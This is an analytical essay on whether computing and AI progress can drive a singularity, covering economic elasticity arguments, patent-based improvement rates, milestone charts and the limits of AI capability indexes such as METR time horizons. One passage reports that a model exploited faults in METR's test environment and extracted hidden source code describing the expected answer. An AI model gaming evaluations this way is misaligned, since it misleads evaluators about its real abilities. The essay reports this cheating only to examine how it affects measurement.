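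A doubled pace of progress would not show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff and computing were growing too. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, one unit of progress leads to G more units through the loop, which lead to G² more, and so on. If G is below one, the total is 1/(1 − G) units. A loop with G at 0.5 would therefore eventually double the pace of progress and hold it there.

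Naam's estimate corresponds to a G of 0.1 to 0.2, which would raise the pace by only 11% to 25%. If METR's estimate of 1.9 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7. That implies a G of about 0.4, above Naam's range but well below one. The calculation assumes the pace has settled, which seems unlikely so soon after researchers began to rely on AI agents. If G is below one, the pace will level off unless the loop grows stronger, but a G above one will keep progress accelerating even when the company stops adding staff and chips.

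## Whether progress in computing stands for progress in technology

Forecasters who expect computing to speed up its own growth still have to explain how that would affect other fields. Kurzweil treated computing as one example of a law that covers all technology. If he was right, other technologies should already be improving about as fast as computers. Vinge expected intelligent machines to speed up progress in other fields, so those fields could lag for now. But as machines take over more work, computing should account for a growing share of what the economy uses and produces.

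### Improvement rates across the patent system

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee tried to estimate how fast nearly every technology improves. Christopher Magee had compiled the computing records with Koh. The three sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 domains, each a group of inventions that perform the same function using the same scientific principles.

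Singh and Triulzi estimated the rates from patent citations because nobody has decades of performance data for so many technologies. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, and these citations form a network. A patent is central if many of the paths through the network pass through it. Earlier work on technologies with known improvement rates had found that those with more central patents tended to improve faster. Singh and Triulzi used that relationship to predict the rates of all the others.

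The estimated rates of improvement range from 1.9% a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8% a year, for software that manages client-server networks. If these are ordinary annual percentages, the slowest technology takes 37 years to double its performance and the fastest takes seven months. Most of the fastest domains are software. The number of patents in a domain had little relation to its rate of improvement.

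These rates are predictions from patents, and a citation may not mean the same thing in software as in mechanical engineering. They also don't measure value, and a small improvement in water treatment could matter more than a large one in network management. Still, the rates vary so widely that errors in individual ones would hardly change the main result. Computing is at the fast end of the range, so a forecaster who tracks it can't treat it as typical of technology.

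Direct measurements of performance show the same spread. The Boeing 707, which began carrying passengers in 1958, cruised at about 950 kilometres an hour, slightly faster than most airliners today. Concorde, which flew more than twice as fast, was in service from 1976 to 2003. US corn yields rose from about 55 bushels an acre in 1960 to 168 in 2015, according to the Department of Agriculture. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and $500 in 2022.

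| Measure | Period | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequenced per dollar | 2001–2022 | Up 78% |
| Operations per dollar of AI chips (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | Up 50% |
| US corn yield per acre | 1960–2015 | Up 2% |
| Cruising speed of ordinary airliners | 1958–2026 | Roughly none |
| New drugs per dollar of research | 1950–2010 | Down 7% |

Some of these measures miss part of the progress. Airlines made flying much cheaper and safer without making it faster, and drug companies had to satisfy stricter regulators and compete with good drugs already on the market. But operations per second also leaves out whatever users care about besides speed.

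### The research effort behind Moore's law

The research devoted to sustaining Moore's law has grown greatly, so the law's regularity doesn't show that engineers have become steadily more inventive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, compares the growth in chip density with the research that went into it. It measures research by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Chip density kept growing at about 35% a year, but doubling it came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

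"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. For chips, it fell by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. Research productivity also fell for crops and medicines. Noahpinion reports that Garicano and Imas found a similar pattern in AI, where progress had accelerated but each unit of it required more research spending than the one before.

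Whether each researcher achieved more in 2014 than in 1971 depends on how progress is measured. The number of transistors added to a chip per researcher was far higher in 2014, because doubling a billion transistors adds more than doubling a few thousand. Bloom and colleagues measure proportional growth, as singularity forecasters do when they fit an exponential. By that measure, each researcher contributed much less in 2014, and the trend stayed steady because the research effort grew rapidly.

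This growth in research undermines the idea that computing improved quickly because technology naturally accelerates. Much of the improvement came from the industry's spending on research, which it could afford because customers kept spending more on chips. Another 18-fold increase in research would be hard to pay for unless the market kept growing or machines took over the research. A field with smaller rewards for progress couldn't have sustained the same effort, so the record of computing is a poor guide to how quickly such a field would improve.

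### Quiggin's elasticity argument

Fast progress in one field can still transform the whole economy if people spend more and more on its products. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) described two possible results of a thousandfold improvement in computers over twenty years. Computers might do mostly what they already did, only faster and at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth would then fade to zero. Or digital methods might replace older ones in a growing share of the economy, and each converted industry would start to improve as fast as computing does. He gave the example of communications, where the rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990.

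Whether total spending on computing rises or falls when its price drops depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much computing and spend 41% more on it. At an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less. At an elasticity of one, they buy twice as much and spend the same.

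In a two-sector example, computing improves by 50% a year, everything else improves by 1%, and computing starts with 5% of all spending. The growth rate of the whole economy is the average of the two sectors' logarithmic growth rates, weighted by spending. The elasticity in the table is the elasticity of substitution, or how readily buyers switch between the two sectors' products as their relative price changes.

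| Elasticity of substitution | Computing's share after 20 years | Growth after 20 years | Computing's share after 40 years | Growth after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (share falls) | 1.1% | 1.4% a year | 0.2% | 1.1% a year |
| 1 (share stays constant) | 5% | 3% a year | 5% | 3% a year |
| 1.2 (share rises) | 20% | 9% a year | 55% | 26% a year |

All three economies start out growing at 3% a year. Their computers improve at the same rate as one another throughout, so a chart of operations per dollar would look identical in all of them.

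Quiggin called this a knife-edge because growth stays steady only when the elasticity is very close to one. The balance need not be as exact as that name suggests. In the example, growth takes 34 years to pass 20% a year at an elasticity of 1.2, but 340 years at 1.02, so an economy slightly out of balance could look stable for several lifetimes.

He also suggested that the elasticity might be close to one because most problems may eventually show the same logarithmic returns to computing as weather forecasting. He admitted that he still had to work this through, but a simple model gives the same result. Suppose C operations are worth a × ln(C) to a buyer, and each operation costs p. The buyer buys until one more operation is worth only its price, so a/C = p. Total spending, pC, then equals a whatever the price, which means the elasticity is one. This result holds only if equal improvements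 in performance are worth the same amount. An improvement that makes a program good enough to replace a worker could be worth far more than the one before.

In 2005 Quiggin thought the elasticity was slightly above one. A commenter on his post disagreed because computers had spread from a couple of government machines in the 1940s to cars and phones, which looked like exponential growth from a tiny base. Another commenter, who sold graphics software to printers, reported that the time to process a job had halved only about once a decade, mostly because of better software. His customers were gaining much less from the hardware than its speed suggested.

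### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Ten years after Quiggin, Nordhaus built the same idea into a growth model in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) and compared it with US data. He defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, and described two ways growth could reach that rate.

On the demand side, consumers would have to shift their spending toward the goods that improve fastest. This happens if the elasticity of substitution between information goods and everything else is above one. Growth then rises toward the rate of the fast sector. If the elasticity is below one, growth falls toward the rate of the slow sector, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

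On the supply side, businesses would have to replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software. Nordhaus's argument for this case runs as follows:

1. Output depends on labour and on capital multiplied by its productivity, A. Labour grows slowly or not at all, and A grows at a constant rate h.
2. If capital can easily replace labour, so that the elasticity of substitution is above one, capital's share of income rises toward 100%. Output, Y, becomes nearly proportional to A × K, where K is the amount of capital.
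3. Savers invest a fixed share of output, s, in new capital, so K grows at the rate s × Y/K.
4. Output therefore grows at the rate h + s × Y/K. But Y/K is proportional to A, which keeps growing, so the growth rate rises without limit.

The supply side is more explosive because capital is used to produce more capital. In Nordhaus's simulation, where A grows at 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25, growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wage growth reaches 200% a year by year 80, even though workers' share of total income approaches zero.

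Nordhaus derived one test from the demand side and six from the supply side. The table shows his results. Its figures for information capital are the sum of equipment and intellectual property.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to goods with falling relative prices | Over 1929–2012 it shifted slightly away from them | Negative |
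| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year over 1949–2014, with a slight decline | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year from 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods become cheaper relative to wages at an increasing rate | The annual fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output from 1960 to 2012 | Negative |
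| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Its share rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth speeds up | It fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Even the two positive results put the singularity a long way off. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. If that share keeps rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. At its average growth rate since 1960, information capital would take about 137 years from 2012 to reach 80% of all capital. Its hardware component had shrunk since 1990, and only intellectual property, which includes software and research, kept the total rising. Nordhaus was unsure why capital's share of income had risen. Housing and measurement errors may explain much of the rise.

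The demand-side test gave mixed results. Nordhaus compared changes in price and spending across up to 90 categories of consumer goods. When he pooled all the periods, a good whose relative price fell by 10% lost about 2% of its share of spending. From 1990 to 2013, goods whose relative prices fell tended to gain share instead, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. The six information sectors he examined gained share as a group, although photographic and video equipment lost share as it got cheaper.

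The price of computers fell about 10% a year relative to other goods, and their share of consumption rose from 2.0% to 2.6% in a decade, which is consistent with an elasticity of about 1.25. These changes added about 0.06 percentage points to annual growth. At the same pace, computers would take more than 150 years to reach half of consumer spending.

### Unmeasured gains and sudden substitution

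Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics missed a surge in productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy 77% of information technology, so any gains they make should show up in their measured output. For the other 23%, he calculated that even a large error would barely affect growth, but he made two arithmetic mistakes in the 2015 paper.

- Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5% of GDP. If statisticians underestimated its productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year, the error for the whole economy would be 0.25 points a year, ten times the 0.025 he gives.
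- He valued the free time that adults spend online at $135 billion a year. His assumptions were 245 million adults, 1.5 hours a day, a third of it personal, and a net value of $9 an hour. Those figures give about $400 billion, or roughly 0.11 points of growth a year where he has 0.04.

The corrected figures total about a third of a percentage point a year. That is noticeable beside productivity growth of 1.3%, so Nordhaus dismissed Varian's complaint too easily. But Nordhaus considered the 10-point error an upper bound, and an extra third of a point is far too small to amount to a singularity. His estimate that a singularity is a century or more away comes from his tests on capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital, which don't depend on these price measurements.

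A more serious weakness of Nordhaus's projections is that they assume the elasticity of substitution stays the same. Computers in 2012 could replace bookkeepers but not nurses or plumbers. If AI systems learned to do most jobs, substitution would become easier within a few years, and a slow trend from earlier decades would give little warning. Nordhaus called his conclusion tentative and proposed repeating the tests as new data arrived. The tests are better suited to detecting a singularity that has started than to ruling out one that depends on a new kind of machine.

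US economic growth from 2002 to 2024 showed no obvious increase over its earlier trend, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited*. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic recession. Kurzweil's chart shows computing per dollar rising by a factor of thousands over roughly the same two decades. He acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

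### Sharov and Gordon on single technologies

The biologists Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, objected to predicting a singularity from computer speed alone. They argued that loans and stock markets direct money to whichever industries are holding back growth. Those industries improve very quickly until they stop being the bottleneck, and then the money moves elsewhere. Some technology will therefore always be growing fastest, but it won't represent the whole civilisation or stay in the lead forever.

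They preferred indicators that don't depend on a single technology. The number of scientific publications doubled every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and the number of patents doubles about every 25 years. They concluded that the complexity of civilisation doubles about every 20 years, while "critical" technologies double about every year. At those rates, the complexity of civilisation would grow fourfold in 40 years, and critical technologies would grow about a trillionfold.

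Their argument about bottlenecks fits well with the findings of Bloom and colleagues, since the money spent on chip research was a response to demand. Their alternative measure, a count of publications, is weaker. It gives a minor paper the same weight as the discovery of penicillin, and researchers who have to publish to keep their jobs can increase the count faster than they add to knowledge. They also thought that computing had already become a cheap commodity and no longer limited most applications, but within a few years a shortage of computing was holding AI developers back.

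Sharov and Gordon themselves extrapolated boldly from a single series. They found that the complexity of genomes had doubled about every 376 million years, and extended that trend back to a single pair of DNA letters. This estimate put the origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, more than five billion years before the Earth formed.

### Kurzweil's reply and the case of medicine

Kurzweil answers that fields now progressing slowly will speed up. In his view, a field becomes an information technology once people can describe its subject as data and work on it with computers, and it then improves exponentially too. He applied this to medicine after the sequencing of the human genome, and expected tiny machines to do the same for manufacturing. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, a reissue of his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, describes how supporters use this reply. They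 argue that it won't matter if cars remain slow, because people will upload their minds and send them at the speed of light, and that goods won't need transport, because machines will assemble them on the spot from atoms.

Photography and music support Kurzweil's use of computing to measure technological progress, but their products are information. Once cameras recorded images as data, taking and sending another picture cost almost nothing. Quiggin could have downloaded the text of Kurzweil's book in minutes, but he waited six weeks for a paper copy to arrive from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a book to come by steamship.

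Medicine is a harder test because Kurzweil named it himself. Sequencing became about 190,000 times cheaper between 2001 and 2022, faster progress than in most of computing. If medicine as a whole had become an information technology, new treatments should have followed at a similar pace. The US Food and Drug Administration's drug centre approved about 24 new drugs a year in 2001–2005 and about 49 a year in 2018–2022. The rate only doubled in 17 years, although some of the newer drugs depend on genetic knowledge that was previously too expensive to collect.

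Faster computers could have shortened the development of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine by two days at most. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on the vaccine's design two days later. Designing the vaccine was an information problem, and researchers solved it at the speed Kurzweil would expect. US regulators authorised the vaccine in December, and most of the eleven months in between were spent manufacturing doses, injecting volunteers and waiting to see who fell ill.

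The same limit applies to any project that is only partly digital. If a drug takes twelve years to develop and only two of those years go to work that computers can speed up, development would still take ten years with infinitely fast computers. Kurzweil's supporters can reply that future simulations will replace clinical trials too, but that requires a model of the human body that regulators would trust over evidence from patients. Cheap sequencing supplies some of the data for such a model but doesn't show that anyone can build one.

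Kurzweil is right that information technology spreads into other fields, but it speeds up only the parts of the work that consist of handling information. How much a field gains depends on how large those parts are, which a curve of computing power doesn't show.

### Cheaper AI and finished work

AI should make this problem easier to study, because it affects work that is already digital. Programmers don't have to wait for clinical trials or ship goods. But useful software also requires people to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it, and faster coding can create a backlog at each of these stages. Organisations may also need years to change how they work.

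Customer support is also largely digital. Eurasia Review's *Moore's Law And The Price Of A Useful Answer* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance fell from $20 to seven cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. The article contrasts this with a study of 5,172 support agents, who resolved 15% more issues an hour with AI assistance. Experienced agents gained less, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The price and productivity figures concern different AI systems, so the 15% gain doesn't measure the effect of the 286-fold fall in price.

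Quiggin returned to elasticity in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), a November repost with a new introduction about AI. After a 286-fold fall in price, buyers have to use 286 times as many tokens to keep the sellers' revenue constant, and the companies building data centres need revenue to grow. Quiggin sees two possible outcomes. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI will grow so fast that it takes over the economy. Otherwise it will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely as they were, and most of the money invested in data centres will be lost. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible" and linked to a chart showing spending on tokens flattening, but added that nobody can tell for sure.

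## Whether capability can be expressed as a single number

If AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves other fields largely unchanged, it is hard to say how much more capable AI has become overall. Forecasting exponential progress requires an answer, because some quantity has to double. Operations per second can double because they are measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero and equal units. An idle machine performs no operations, and going from one trillion per second to two trillion adds as much as going from two trillion to three trillion.

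Many useful measures are not ratio scales, which have equal steps and a true zero. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, with equal steps but an arbitrary zero. This means 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ranking of chess players is an ordinal scale, which shows who is ahead but not by how much. An ordinal scale is enough to call one AI system better than another. Saying that progress has sped up requires an interval scale, and saying that capability doubles every year requires a ratio scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability is even a trustworthy interval scale.

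### One record, four trends

The table follows an invented series of AI systems, one released each year, and describes their progress in four ways.

| Year | Longest task solved, in minutes of human work | Index points | Score on a fixed test | 60 ÷ (160 − index points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 110 | 73% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 120 | 88% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 64 | 130 | 95% | 2 |
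| 4 | 256 | 140 | 98% | 3 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 150 | 99% | 6 |

Measured in minutes, capability grows exponentially, quadrupling every year. The index rises in a straight line, and the test score flattens as it nears 100%. If the index gains another ten points in year 6, the last column becomes infinite, which is a finite-time singularity produced entirely by relabelling.

All four columns rank the systems in the same order, and a formula converts any column into any other. The index, for example, is 100 + 5 × log2(minutes). So more results of the same kind could not show which column truly measures capability. A forecaster who prefers one column needs a reason from outside these results, such as evidence that buyers pay in proportion to it.

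The same problem appears in real data on OpenAI's models. Many people were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On the capability score of Ho and colleagues, the later step was possibly twice as large as the earlier one, though they had little data on the oldest models. Another measure is time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. Lewis calculates that the later step was about 30 times as large as the earlier one on this measure.

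### Choosing the weights

Economists face a similar difficulty when they measure the output of an economy that produces both bread and haircuts. They weight each product by its price. Nordhaus described an ideal index of computer performance that would do the same for a changing mix of tasks, from addition to flight simulation, chess and DNA sequencing. For a task that nobody yet buys, it would use the reservation price, the price at which demand falls to zero.

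He didn't build this index, because there was almost no information on which tasks people used computers for, how important each task was, or what it was worth. He also had no way to account for software, data transmission and the other things that make a fast processor useful. Instead, he linked tests of different tasks end to end.

Without a price for each task, we may be unable to tell which of two machines is more advanced. Suppose an older machine is better at translation and a newer one is better at repairing programs. Even if we know that each translation is worth $1, the ranking can depend on how much each repair is worth.

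| Machine | Translations per hour | Repairs per hour | Hourly value at $2 a repair | Hourly value at $4 a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 100 | 10 | $120 | $140 |
| Newer | 20 | 40 | $100 | $180 |

The newer machine is 17% worse than the older one at $2 a repair and 29% better at $4. The ranking reverses at about $2.67, so it depends on the price of a repair as well as on the machines.

Nordhaus suggested a Törnqvist index, which weights the growth in each task by its average share of spending at the two dates. If repairs cost $2 at the older machine's date and $4 at the newer one's, their share of spending was 17% at first and 89% later, an average of 53%. The logarithm of the index is then 0.47 × ln(0.2) + 0.53 × ln(4), or about −0.03, which means a fall of 3%. This is a sensible compromise between the other two answers, but it still requires the prices that Nordhaus could not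 find.

It is unclear whether the newer machine here represents progress only because it is worse at something. If it did four times as many translations and 40 times as many repairs, any set of weights would show progress. But the size of the gain could be anything from 4-fold to 40-fold depending on the weights, a difference of more than three doublings.

### Counting milestones

Some forecasters avoid choosing tasks by counting historic breakthroughs. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis combined 13 lists of turning points since the Big Bang into 28 milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. He also assumed that all 28 were equally important, so the complexity each one added is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. A milestone followed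 by a 50-year gap adds a hundred times as much complexity as one followed by a 5,000-year gap.

Modis fitted a logistic curve and concluded that the growth of complexity was already at about its fastest and would soon slow down, so Sandberg lists him as a proponent of the singularity as an inflexion point. Kurzweil drew nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same material. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he plotted milestones from 15 lists, including Modis's, on logarithmic axes, with the time before the present on one axis and the time to the next milestone on the other. The points fell close to a straight line, which he took as evidence of steady acceleration toward the singularity.

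The biologist P. Z. Myers objected to an earlier version of the chart because Kurzweil had chosen the events himself. Using 15 lists by other people was a reasonable answer to that objection, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the compilers share. People know more about recent events and divide them more finely. Adding one milestone halfway through a 50-year gap creates two 25-year gaps, which doubles the measured rate of change under Modis's definition.

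A compiler with this bias can produce Kurzweil's straight line even if nothing in the world is accelerating. Suppose someone lists one event from ten billion years ago, one from a billion, one from 100 million, and so on down to ten years ago. The time from each event to the next is 90% of the earlier event's age, so the points lie exactly on a line. A compiler using the same rule in the year 1500 would have drawn the same line, pointing to 1500. The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection to Kurzweil's chart. It seems to me the most damaging of the three because better lists would not fix it.

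The lists are also not fully independent, because their compilers relied on many of the same textbooks. Averaging 15 lists would cut the typical error by a factor of 3.9 if their errors were unrelated, but by a factor of only 1.4 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5 with one another. That is about the same reduction as averaging two independent lists.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores on AI tests are better evidence than milestones, because other people can repeat the tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one number, according to Epoch AI. Its central equation gives the score that a model m should achieve on a benchmark b:

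Score = σ[α(C − D)]

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts α(C − D) into a score between 0 and 100%. With a slope of one, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below scores 27%.

The method estimates C, D and α together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A model therefore gets more credit for doing well on benchmarks where other strong models score poorly. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can also compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

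Epoch AI then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. These anchors are arbitrary, so percentage comparisons between scores are meaningless. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but it would be 67% higher if Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50. Differences between scores are supposed to be meaningful, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

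Lewis objects that the equal steps come from the choice of S-curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, which fitted the scores about equally well. Going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark is nearly twice as large a gain as going from 50% to 73% on the S-curve, but less than half as large on the straight line. Lewis considers this fairly minor for the overall trend, since other benchmarks help to place each model, but the choice of curve can change the size of the gap between two similar models.

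Lewis is more concerned that the tests change along with the models. The ECI appears to rise faster from 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models and test designers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. He finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The apparent acceleration could therefore come partly from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, because the ECI's equation includes the slopes and may have corrected for them properly.

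METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before also assumes that every point on the index represents the same amount of improvement, because it compares two slopes on Anthropic's version of the index. Suppose a model line gains ten points in one year, from 140 to 150, and 19 points in the next, from 150 to 169. If a point above 150 represented half as much improvement as a point below it, progress would have slowed by 5%. There is no particular reason to expect a distortion that large, but the index alone can't rule it out.

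### A general factor and a Claude factor

A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model's rank in one subject is a good guide to its rank in another.

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined this pattern with principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum that accounts for the most of what remains. The first sum accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, which is what a general ability would produce.

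The second component was only just distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, which had not made its models equally strong in mathematics.

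Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI filled the gaps using the results of the five most similar models. That probably makes the tests look somewhat more alike than they are. Other researchers have disagreed about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), with a study by Ilić from the same year, which found a single factor.

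Even a strong general factor has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want all of them. Test scores would look much the same in both cases, but the difference matters for a forecast because contingent progress stays general only while developers keep paying to improve each ability. Epoch AI took the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent case, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as possibly stronger evidence.

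### Time horizons

METR's time horizon seems to avoid the problem of arbitrary units, because minutes have a true zero. METR (2026) tests each model several times on about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and relates its success rate to the time a person needs:

Probability of success = σ[β(log h − log t)]

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon is 71 minutes when β is 0.6 and three hours when β is 1.

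The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person. The model's chance of success can also be far from even on individual tasks of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

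The human times depend on who does the work. METR mostly hires skilled contractors who are new to the task, and Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast on tasks from maintaining its code. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises the human sample as very small and biased. If contractors were ten times too slow on every task, all the horizons would shrink tenfold but the doubling time would stay the same. The forecast date for reaching a fixed threshold would then be 3.3 doublings later.

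Task difficulty rises unevenly with the time humans need. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A steady doubling time can hide changes in how fast capability is improving.

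Treating minutes as units of capability also leads to strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that gain of 426 is larger than all the progress AI had made up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what most people mean by capability. On METR's tests, each extra 6% of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. The exponential growth in the horizon therefore comes from a roughly linear rise in the share of tasks solved.

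### How far one measurement can move

Opus 4.6 also shows how uncertain a single horizon can be. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours around the central estimate of 12. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the remaining tasks gave little evidence of where it would fail. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to about seven hours.

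METR also tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, which kept the predicted success rate high on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

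Changing the tasks can also change the measured progress between models. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The measured gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore became 2.4 or 3.6 times as large, depending on the GPT-4 version, though the models had not changed. This is the index-number problem again, because a new mix of tasks amounts to a new set of weights.

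METR (2026) calculated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways that June, and the result depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
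| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of four months, that is about a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method and is sensible for judging whether a model does the work as instructed. It may understate what the model could do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

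The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. Developers connect a model to a task through a scaffold, or harness, which manages its tools and memory. The same model might solve 60% of a set of puzzles with a standard scaffold and 99% with one designed by its developer. The Stanford AIMS Lab therefore treats the model and its scaffold together as the thing being tested.

Both results would be useful. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison with other models, while the other shows what a customer with the right software might achieve. But a chart that mixed them would show a large advance even though the model had not changed. The results differ by 39 percentage points, or by a factor of 66 in the odds of success.

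### When an imperfect index is good enough

An index can predict well even if its units are imperfect. If every task improved fourfold, any set of weights would give a fourfold gain, and the problem in the two-machine example would disappear. Averaging also removes much of the noise in individual tests. Suppose ten tests share one underlying factor and each pair of tests correlates at 0.73. Each test then correlates with the factor at 0.85, but their average correlates with it at 0.98.

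METR's own checks offer some support for a single number. METR repeatedly removed one family of related tasks, fitted its logistic curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. The most accurate version of the curve had the same slope for all models, so models differed only in their time horizon. Adding a second number for each model made the predictions slightly worse, at least on METR's tasks.

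High correlations are weaker evidence than they appear if the models come from different years. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will differ on almost any task. Suppose 73% of the variation in each of two tests comes from the release date and the rest is unrelated. The tests will have a correlation of 0.73 across all models and none at all among models released on the same day. A forecaster can check for this in several ways:

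1. Build the index without one benchmark, and see how well it predicts the scores on that benchmark.
2. Repeat the check using only models released within a few months of one another.
3. Divide the benchmarks at random into two halves, build an index from each, and see whether both speed up at the same time.
4. Compare the index with results on an unusual task that developers have not trained their models to do.

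Epoch AI has proposed a version of the last check, but points out that outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Test designers also tend to publicise tasks that the best models fail, which would make the general factor look weaker than it is.

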